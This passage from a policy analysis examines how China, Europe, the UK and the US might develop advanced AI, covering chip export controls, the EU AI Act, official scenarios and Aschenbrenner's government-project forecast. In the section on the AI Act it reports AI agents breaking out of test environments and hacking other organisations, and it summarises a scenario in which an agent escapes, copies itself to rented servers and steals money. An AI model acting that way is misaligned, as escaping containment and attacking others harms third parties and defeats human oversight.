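Beijing also decides which foreign chips its companies may buy. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* that in July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, among others, that they could buy some Nvidia H200s. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

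An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. If one developer ran all 200,000 for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 35 times the amount used to train GPT-4. But several companies had to share them, and all 200,000 chips would have equalled only about a ninth of the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Beijing therefore chose to leave its developers with fewer good chips than they could have bought. It wanted to protect demand for Chinese chips, and it had cybersecurity concerns about American ones. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought coming first would be decisive, would probably have taken every H200 it could get. The restriction makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest in which Washington might cut off the supply again. The restriction is stronger evidence for Stokes's conclusion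 than the wording of the plan, because Beijing gave up useful chips to impose it.

This support is spread across many competing companies and local governments, so it does not amount to a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Wire China describes the race to AGI as one between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. A secret project is possible, but a large one would have to draw chips and staff from well-known companies. The fictional Chinese effort in AI 2027 and RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario both involve much more centralisation than the public evidence shows.

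### What export controls have slowed

The US has progressively tightened its export controls since October 2022. Training compute depends on the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the training time. The controls reduce only the first two, and Chinese policymakers have responded by trying to raise utilisation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), thinks the controls prompted the plan's policies for getting more out of existing compute.

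Beijing's decision to admit any H200s suggests that the controls have slowed training. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. James reports that Chinese chips had taken over much of the domestic market by then, but the bottleneck implies that they did not meet every need. Officials have also pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026).

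The controls have not kept the best American chips out of China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. At 1.1 to 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that is between 1.1 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents, about as much compute as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The chips are presumably spread among many owners, so no Chinese developer has gained a supply like Anthropic's. The estimate comes from a single research firm. On 3 December 2026, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines what his testimony left unanswered.

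Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not let Nvidia sell to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks the training may have taken place in foreign data centres.

Hardware controls do even less to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect output from American models. If so, those developers got part of the benefit of American training compute without owning the chips.

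Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two to three, and argues that denying compute is unlikely to preserve a lead. But such comparisons miss any stronger models that American companies keep for internal use. A Chinese developer can stay three months behind by distilling each new American model, but to get ahead it would need to make the next advance itself, and a shortage of chips for experiments would hurt that work most. Chip controls may therefore do little to widen the gap between released models but still lower the chance that China builds transformative AI first.

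### US policy on chip sales in December 2026

Washington has wavered on selling AI chips to China. In 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s there, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut. By July 2026 exports had been "minimal", Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. It stopped shipping them in November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing had already refused most deliveries, Technopolis News reports.

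A new Commerce Department rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies worldwide. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, although the rule exempts many American-owned buyers.

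"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. That many chips would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, about an eighth of GPT-4's total. The limit covers linked data centres as well as single sites. A Chinese developer could still use several small, unconnected suppliers for experiments or for running finished models, but a frontier training run would be very difficult.

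Congress may go further. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026) described at least four bills under discussion in November, including one that would make companies track their chips. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, though the government could still license H200s case by case. The Commerce Department has also left a gap by suspending, until 10 January 2027, a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

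Some of the most vocal participants in this debate have money at stake. Huang argued for years that the US should not give up the Chinese market, where Nvidia risked losing customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls restrain.

### Influence without being first

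Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which lets them gain users without having the most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

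The committee attributes the spread partly to policy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports a different reason from Chinese developers, who argue that open weights let cybersecurity teams inspect and modify a model for defence.

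The two Republican committee chairs compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecoms manufacturers whose products Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the warning that removal could again take years. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which partly supports the warning. But a downloaded model keeps working if relations with its developer break down, so Airbnb could keep using its copy of Qwen even if Alibaba stopped all exports.

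Beijing's leverage would come from later versions of Chinese models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company that had built its products around Chinese models would then have to accept new terms, fall behind or switch. China could gain this influence with the world's second-best models, provided they were good enough and cheaper than the best. This is why the chairs want an American open-weight alternative.

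Free release also lets foreign attackers use the models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level close to Mythos Preview. The committee says Mythos Preview's American developer had judged that model too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards on Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars, and neither Zhipu nor the Chinese government could then withdraw the copies already in circulation.

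### Who decides

Company executives appear to decide when training starts and stops, within limits that the state sets through chip permits, subsidised compute and pressure to buy domestic hardware. Their ambitions can also go further than the plan's cautious language. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a review of recent Chinese statements on AI, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The party could probably overrule any of these companies in a crisis, but there is no public evidence that officials run the training themselves.

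The companies hold their own closed models, while anyone may hold a copy of the open-weight ones. State-owned shareholders own part of some developers, which gives them a claim on the business but not necessarily possession of the model. The government's veto is strongest before release. Certain services must file their algorithms and pass security assessments, and the government promises in its five-year plan to strengthen both requirements. It largely loses its veto over an open-weight model once the developer publishes it.

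China has no comprehensive AI law. In March 2026 aisafetychina expected lawmakers to keep adding AI provisions to existing legislation, as they had done with the Cybersecurity Law. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that on 3 November the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Without a published draft, it is unclear how much this will bind developers.

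Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, might leave AI pursuing unintended aims and could even endanger humanity's existence. According to Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, no outlet of comparable authority had used stronger words about existential risk. The review by jacquesthibs, which reports Sheehan's reading, adds that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the essay puts loss of control on the party's agenda at a time when Chinese developers openly discuss AI that improves itself.

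Stokes assumes that either the US or China might reach AGI first and advises Washington to prepare for both outcomes. Stokes recommends an exercise on when the US might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI programme, preparations to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China succeeds, and talks with Beijing. Those talks have begun at the highest level. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting gives little further detail.

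## Europe: a programme bound by rights law

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) estimated that European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders. RAND Europe published the study with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and the research runs to November 2025. The evidence suggests that the gap comes more from a shortage of money and slow approval of data centres than from Europe's laws putting individual rights first, which critics often blame. Europe is unlikely to build transformative AI first, and relaxing its rights law would do little to change that.

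### How far behind Europe is

The estimate of the gap rests mainly on Mistral, the French company that leads European AI development. Its best model at the time scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85.1 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Europe also produced only three notable models in 2024, against 40 from the US and 15 from China. That count leaves out Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

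A lag of less than a year can still be very costly. Mistral's revenue was $30 million in 2024, while OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025. Negele and colleagues expect the gap to grow as leading companies use AI to automate more of their own research.

The EU hosts nearly 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, against about 75 per cent for the US and 14 per cent for China. These shares come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. If 5 per cent is right, the EU had between 600,000 and 800,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, roughly as many as xAI was using, or more. Europe therefore has enough hardware for a large training run, but no European developer controls it. According to a Commission assessment cited in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s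 AI Gigafactories* (2026), data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Rights law, money and power

The first argument against rights law concerns training data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collected personal data for one service needs a new legal basis to train a model on it. People can also ask a company to erase their data, which is technically hard once the company has trained a model on it. In June 2024 Meta paused AI training on its European users' data after complaints from the privacy group NOYB and an intervention by the Irish regulator.

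Meta's case shows that the law binds foreign companies too, but it burdens European developers more. The GDPR covers all the personal data that a company established in the EU processes, wherever the people concerned live. A company with no EU base has to comply only when it serves or monitors people in the EU. American companies also hold far more user data.

Data of this kind matter less than they did. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which AI systems produce and filter if a company has the compute, and on specialised material from experts, which takes money. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, cannot easily explain the gap either, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Investors may have held back earlier because they expected strict rules, but Negele and colleagues do not estimate the size of that effect.

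European AI start-ups are short of capital. In the first half of 2024, those in the EU received about 6 per cent, or roughly $2 billion, of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing alone in 2025. Pension funds are a major source of long-term investment, and their assets equal 32 per cent of GDP in the EU, compared with 142 per cent in the US. Thirty per cent of Europe's start-ups worth over $1 billion moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the US.

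Energy in Europe is both expensive and slow to obtain. Industrial electricity cost 158 per cent more in the EU than in the US in 2023. An H100 that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $980 at an assumed American price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and about $2,530 at the corresponding European price. The difference each year is around 5 per cent of the cost of a $30,000 chip, which is a handicap but not prohibitive. The wait is harder to overcome, because a new data centre takes about 48 months on average to win approval, a delay caused by planning law rather than rights law.

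If the EU repealed the GDPR, Mistral would have more data but still could not afford to train at OpenAI's scale. With OpenAI's budget, it could rent chips abroad, pay experts and generate synthetic data under the present rules. Lack of capital therefore looks like the main constraint, and it largely explains the lack of compute.

Britain complicates this conclusion. It has its own version of the GDPR but no equivalent of the AI Act, its pension assets equal its GDP, and about as many top AI researchers work there as in all of continental Europe. Yet its leading AI laboratory belongs to Google. Large pools of savings do not help a developer much if fund managers will not risk billions on a training run.

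### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. About 2,900 H100s could perform that much computation in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so the threshold is well below the scale of frontier training runs.

Builders of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. For a model above the threshold, the builder must also:

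- notify the Commission
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

The EU AI Act sets no upper limit on training compute, and builders do not need a licence to start a training run. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the Act. Its duties add to a builder's costs but do not stop anyone from training a transformative model in Europe.

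Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, and fine the builder up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's sales for 2026 came to $40 billion, the largest possible fine would be $1.2 billion, less than a tenth of the $15 billion a year the company may pay for xAI's data centres. Losing access to a market of some 440 million people would be a more serious threat.

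An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties apply to AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The delay mainly helps companies that sell or use such systems, and leaves the duties on builders of the largest models in place.

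The first test of the Commission's new enforcement powers concerns two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked the companies for information in October. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

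The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches so far. If the lawyers are right, a company could train a transformative model, use it only for its own research and stay largely beyond the Commission's powers. The EU would then have authority over the first public release in Europe, but not over whoever trains such a model first.

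The AI Office also has limited resources. It started with a budget of €46 million, less than half the £100 million initially given to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but has no comparable enforcement powers. Negele and colleagues found that rigid pay and hiring rules make it hard for the office to recruit technical experts, and that it has no mandate for defence or national security. France has grouped several existing bodies into an AI security institute, while Germany has none. European governments may therefore learn late that a company is close to AGI.

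### Public compute and a joint laboratory

The EU already runs AI Factories, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes as hubs that use public supercomputers to develop generative AI. Its larger plan is to build AI gigafactories, which the Commission originally conceived as having at least 100,000 advanced chips each. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) notes that the EU had committed only about €1 billion and that the chips would still be American.

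Most of the €30 billion is private money that the Commission hopes to attract. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts the public share at over €10 billion and the hoped-for private share at €20 billion. According to Open Future, the EU plans to contribute €5 billion, which the participating states must at least match. Of the EU's €5 billion, €4 billion depends on a post-2027 EU budget that governments have yet to adopt. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about 20 times the €30 billion in 2026 alone.

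Private consortia must build the sites, and the EU and member states promise in advance to buy computing time on them instead of paying for construction directly. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. The consortia need other customers for the remaining capacity, and the tender allows American cloud companies to be those customers. Services that those companies offer from a gigafactory may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Europe could thus subsidise data centres that mainly run American models.

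The gigafactories would still be useful to a European builder. If each has 100,000 chips that are 2.5 times as fast as an H100, one site running at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about 43 times as much as was used to train GPT-4. All seven together would equal 1.75 million H100s, about what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But the original target for opening the first sites was 2027–8, and the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. Even with all seven sites to itself, a European developer would have only about as much compute as OpenAI had two or three years earlier.

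Europe also has two plans for joint model development, both called the Frontier AI Initiative. The Commission's version would bring companies and universities together, hold competitions to develop open frontier models, and give the winners free time on public supercomputers. France and Germany announced the other at a summit in November 2025, explicitly to compete at the frontier and attract leading researchers. Neither had a published budget by the end of that month. The Commission planned to set up its version in early 2026, so its researchers would have had to begin on the smaller AI Factories. A separate scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and supports scientific uses of AI.

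### Five scenarios from Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how far one actor dominates its development. The company names are fictional.

| Scenario | Who builds | Concentration | Europe's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Many companies, with an American one in front | Falls as progress slows | Gains ground with open-weight models |
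| Big AI | Five American companies | High, with China over a year behind | Develops a rival model in one ending and loses American services in the other |
| Diplomacy | American and Chinese companies | High, and in one ending only a few firms hold licences | Provides compute for safety research |
| Arms race | A secret US partnership with three companies, and a Chinese state consortium | Two national projects | Tries to mediate, and gains its own advanced AI in one ending |
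| Take-off | One American and one Chinese company pull ahead, both with state backing | Very high | Concentrates on adopting AI safely |

The method favours American leadership. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 512 ways, and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or less useful. One condition is that a single developer leads everyone else by at least a year. Another is that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both can hold only if the leader is not American. The think tank ruled out that combination at the start unless there is an international safety agreement, so without one, no scenario can have a Chinese or European developer leading by a year or more.

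The two endings of Big AI are the most informative about Europe, because both begin with the US restricting powerful open-weight models. In "Silicon blackmail", Brussels responds by enforcing its digital laws more aggressively. Two American companies suspend their European services, and the other three later threaten to leave. The Commission refuses to give way, and the companies pause operations. The damage is severe because European businesses have no good substitute.

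In "The agent economy", a European company trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One American company carries out its threat to leave, but four stay and Europe copes. The European model is not the world's best, but it only has to be good enough for Europe to bear losing the American ones. Building such a model is a more realistic aim for the gigafactories than building transformative AI first, but the timetable looks optimistic. In the story, the first gigafactory is nearly complete in 2027, whereas in reality the Commission began seeking bidders only in July 2026.

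Europe gains influence by a different route in the "Multipolar world" ending of Arms race. After a nuclear standoff, the US and China agree to limit military AI but cannot verify each other's compliance. The EU and several neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories. The EU then argues that it cannot monitor systems it does not understand, and wins consent to develop its own advanced AI under joint American and Chinese supervision. This ending rests on the strong assumption that two rivals that distrust each other would accept a third power at the frontier.

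The scenarios' content dates from April 2025, and parts of it can already be compared with events. In Plateau, investment dries up and progress stalls by late 2026, and neither has happened. In Diplomacy, an AI agent escapes, copies itself to rented servers and steals money, which prompts a global summit and a joint research effort in early 2028. Real agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. Those incidents were less dramatic, and in Europe they have so far led to an exchange of letters with the Commission. Still, they suggest that a warning of this kind may not be enough to produce a treaty.

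### Five scenarios from the UK government

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five possible futures for testing their policies. It scores each future on six scales but does not estimate its likelihood. On the scale for distribution and access, 1 means a few companies and countries monopolise frontier AI, and 5 means many compete and access is wide.

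| Scenario | Who builds | Distribution score | The UK's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The US keeps a narrow lead over China | 3 | AI is cheap but adds little to growth |
| Open Frontier | American, European and Chinese developers | 5 | Less dependent on the US, but more exposed to cyberattacks |
| Augmented Growth | Several American companies | 3 | Shares safety standards with its allies |
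| Transformation Economy | Two American companies | 1 | Depends on the US, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| Take-Off | A partnership between the US government and leading companies, with a nationalised Chinese sector close behind | 2 | Gets limited access months after the US government |

The score reflects more than concentration. Take-Off scores higher than Transformation Economy even though a single partnership controls the most advanced American systems, perhaps because China remains close behind and the public can still buy slightly older models cheaply. The descriptions are a better guide than the score to who holds power.

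The scenarios deliberately leave out any policy response by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and see how it performs. The UK's weakness in several scenarios is therefore partly an assumption. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning constraints force the country to rely on computing in continental Europe, but a British government could reform planning or subsidise power. The scenarios do include government action in the US and China, which merge or nationalise their AI companies. A reader could easily mistake the omission of a UK response for evidence that middle powers are helpless.

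Britain has gained some influence without owning a frontier company. Negele and colleagues attribute this to the expertise in its AI Security Institute and technology ministry, where at least 300 people work on AI policy and on tracking the technology. The institute has wide access to leading American models for testing. That access depends on American goodwill, but a government with it is less likely to be surprised.

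The EU has a stronger bargaining asset in ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print nearly all advanced AI chips. Europe could in theory withhold machines or maintenance to gain access to frontier models, but ASML depends on American lasers and staff, and the US can use its export rules to stop the company's sales. In the Brussels think tank's Arms race scenario, Washington does this to European equipment makers without warning. Europe also relies on the US for security and cloud services, so it would suffer badly in any escalation.

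### Who would control a European model

Company executives would decide when to start and stop training. At a gigafactory, public authorities could choose how to use the computing time they had bought, but they would not control what other customers trained. A joint laboratory might give governments more say, depending on terms they have not published.

The developer would hold the finished model unless it released the weights, which winners of the Commission's competitions are meant to do. The Commission could block the sale of a model within the EU but not its use elsewhere.

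The GDPR, copyright law and the AI Act would all bind a commercial builder. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence project could avoid many of the limits that make the European programme distinctive.

Negele and colleagues assume that the US leads, that China is 3 to 6 months behind it, and that AGI will plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They recommend that the Commission's president first order a six-month study of how to prepare, because spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres could be wasteful if the technology changes. This advice is reasonable if AGI is at least four years away. If an American company builds AGI in 2027, the first gigafactories may not be open yet, and Europe's most urgent task will be to negotiate access to it.

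## Aschenbrenner's forecast of a US government project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He made the case in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay that many people in Silicon Valley read. By December 2026 much of what he predicted about AI had happened, but the government project had not. His argument about espionage is a good reason for the state to guard AI companies more closely, but a weaker reason to expect it to take charge of them.

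The argument has four steps:

1. More compute and better algorithms lead to AGI within a few years, and soon afterwards to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.
2. Superintelligence is so useful in war that a lead of months could be decisive.
3. Start-ups cannot protect it from Chinese spies.
4. Once officials understand this, the government takes the helm, the leading companies merge more or less "voluntarily", and Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power.

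Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but most of the chapter explains why the country needs a government project, and governments often fail to do what they need to do. To support his prediction that the government will act, he draws an analogy to early 2020, when officials played down Covid until March and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks.

### Scaling to AGI

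Aschenbrenner projected that effective compute would grow by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 in four years. He compared the 2019 model GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever secondary-school pupil. He argued that another jump of that size would produce something like an expert worker, and that millions of copies could then do AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year.

The hardware forecast has held up well. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents and draw a gigawatt. OpenAI was using 1.74 million by the end of 2025, although it spread them over several sites and many purposes. The step from hardware to AGI is less certain, because the comparison with schoolchildren is a loose analogy. AI can now outdo people with doctorates at hard problems and still be unable to do every intellectual task a human can. Even so, the first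 premise looks stronger than it did in 2024.

### Why armies do not run power stations

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Even if he is right, the government would not have to run the development of superintelligence. Armies need electricity, steel and explosives to fight, and private companies supply most of each. The internet began as a Defense Department project and was later privatized. The government buys all of these from private companies, and often isn't their largest customer.

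Governments can leave these industries open because the military secrets lie in the last few steps of production. A rival with electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Similarly, an intelligence agency could rent an ordinary AI model and keep only its own data, tools and instructions secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of their supply chain, so they may be a poor guide to how the state will handle AI.

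The best reply is that the hard step in AI is a different one, training the model, which takes billions of dollars' worth of chips. A few engineers can build useful tools around a model in months. A thief who copies the model skips the expensive training, much as if he had stolen enriched uranium.

The dispute therefore depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. A better missile would still need factories, tests and trained crews, but cyberattacks require very little extra work, since Zhipu's open-weight model can already build complete attack tools on its own. This gives the state a reason to control who can use the most dangerous models. It could do so by vetting staff and restricting sales, without directing the training.

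Aschenbrenner's own historical examples include the B-29 bomber, which Boeing developed under contract at a higher cost than the Manhattan Project. He accepts that an AGI project might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalisation. This makes his forecast more plausible but harder to test, because a large defence contract might count as fulfilling it. A stricter test would require a government-led project, with officials in charge of training.

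### The case from espionage

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to require a government project. Harris and Harris (2025) make this case in the most detail in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They wrote the report for their company, Gladstone AI, after interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, special forces operators and data centre builders. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company.

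Harris and Harris's most useful point is that protecting a model from theft also requires protecting its data centre from sabotage. If an attacker disables a data centre that no spy can enter, the project must either stop work while its rivals advance or move the model to an ordinary data centre, where spies can copy it. Harris and Harris describe an attack costing $20,000 that could put a multibillion-dollar site out of action for six months, and a fix that would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

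Other weaknesses would take years to repair. Some data centre components have no supplier outside China. Attackers can also read what a computer is doing from the electromagnetic signals it gives off, and preventing this requires a different building layout. Teams studying the problem told Harris and Harris that they did not think existing data centres could reach the necessary standard. Intelligence specialists also warned that spies could tap the links between distant sites. If so, a secure project could not solve its electricity problem by spreading a training run across the country. It would need one enormous site, which China would notice and probably try to sabotage.

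Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the text. The public cases they cite include a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and hackers' acquisition of a Microsoft encryption key. None involves the theft of a frontier model's parameters, and their evidence for such theft comes from unnamed insiders.

In 2026, Washington showed that it takes the threat of Chinese espionage seriously. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports on a House hearing in June at which some witnesses described decades of technology theft and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee attributed much of China's apparent progress to distillation from American models, and found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

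A guarded data centre would not stop either practice. The surest way to end distillation is to stop selling the model, but that would also end the revenue from sales. Military secrecy can also fail, as it did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project.

Harris and Harris suggest a partnership in which the Energy Department supervises, companies build the models, and investors earn money from any that are safe to sell. They do not recommend that officials run the research, which most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, thought the state would do badly. The government would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, because investors have little reason to. Congress could hardly fund the rest. Harris and Harris noted that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300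 billion in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. The $740 billion planned for 2026 would be nearly half of that budget.

### The Commission's recommendation

Congress received a formal proposal for a government AGI project well before Aschenbrenner expected the question to dominate Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024).

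The request was the first of 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX rating", which would put its orders ahead of most other defence orders. They also wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies (The Washington Times, 2024). But they gave no specific investment strategy, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, and their recommendations did not mention AI safety.

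Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the idea by saying that "China is racing towards AGI". The evidence for a national race was weak. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memos to the President*, written in January 2025, named two Beijing research institutes that openly pursue AGI. This shows that some Chinese researchers want AGI, but not that the state is running a single effort. The memo also proposed that the United States instead pursue several parallel "moonshots", including a computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general's command. Parallel teams could try different methods, whereas merging the leading companies would put most of the talent behind one plan.

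The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission then turned to other issues. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal for a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the commissioners also wanted a national programme for quantum technology.

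Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who had discussed the AGI proposal with Axios (2025), were chair and vice chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission by the time it published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The AI recommendations described in Radio Free Asia's 美国会对华年度报告出炉 (2026) are about security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and making chip exporters prove that sales to China do not take capacity needed in the US. The article mentions no AGI project.

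### When a crash programme can work

A government can be unable to develop AGI however much it spends. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when AGI was one Manhattan Project away. In their example, even if the US had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which problems to spend the money on.

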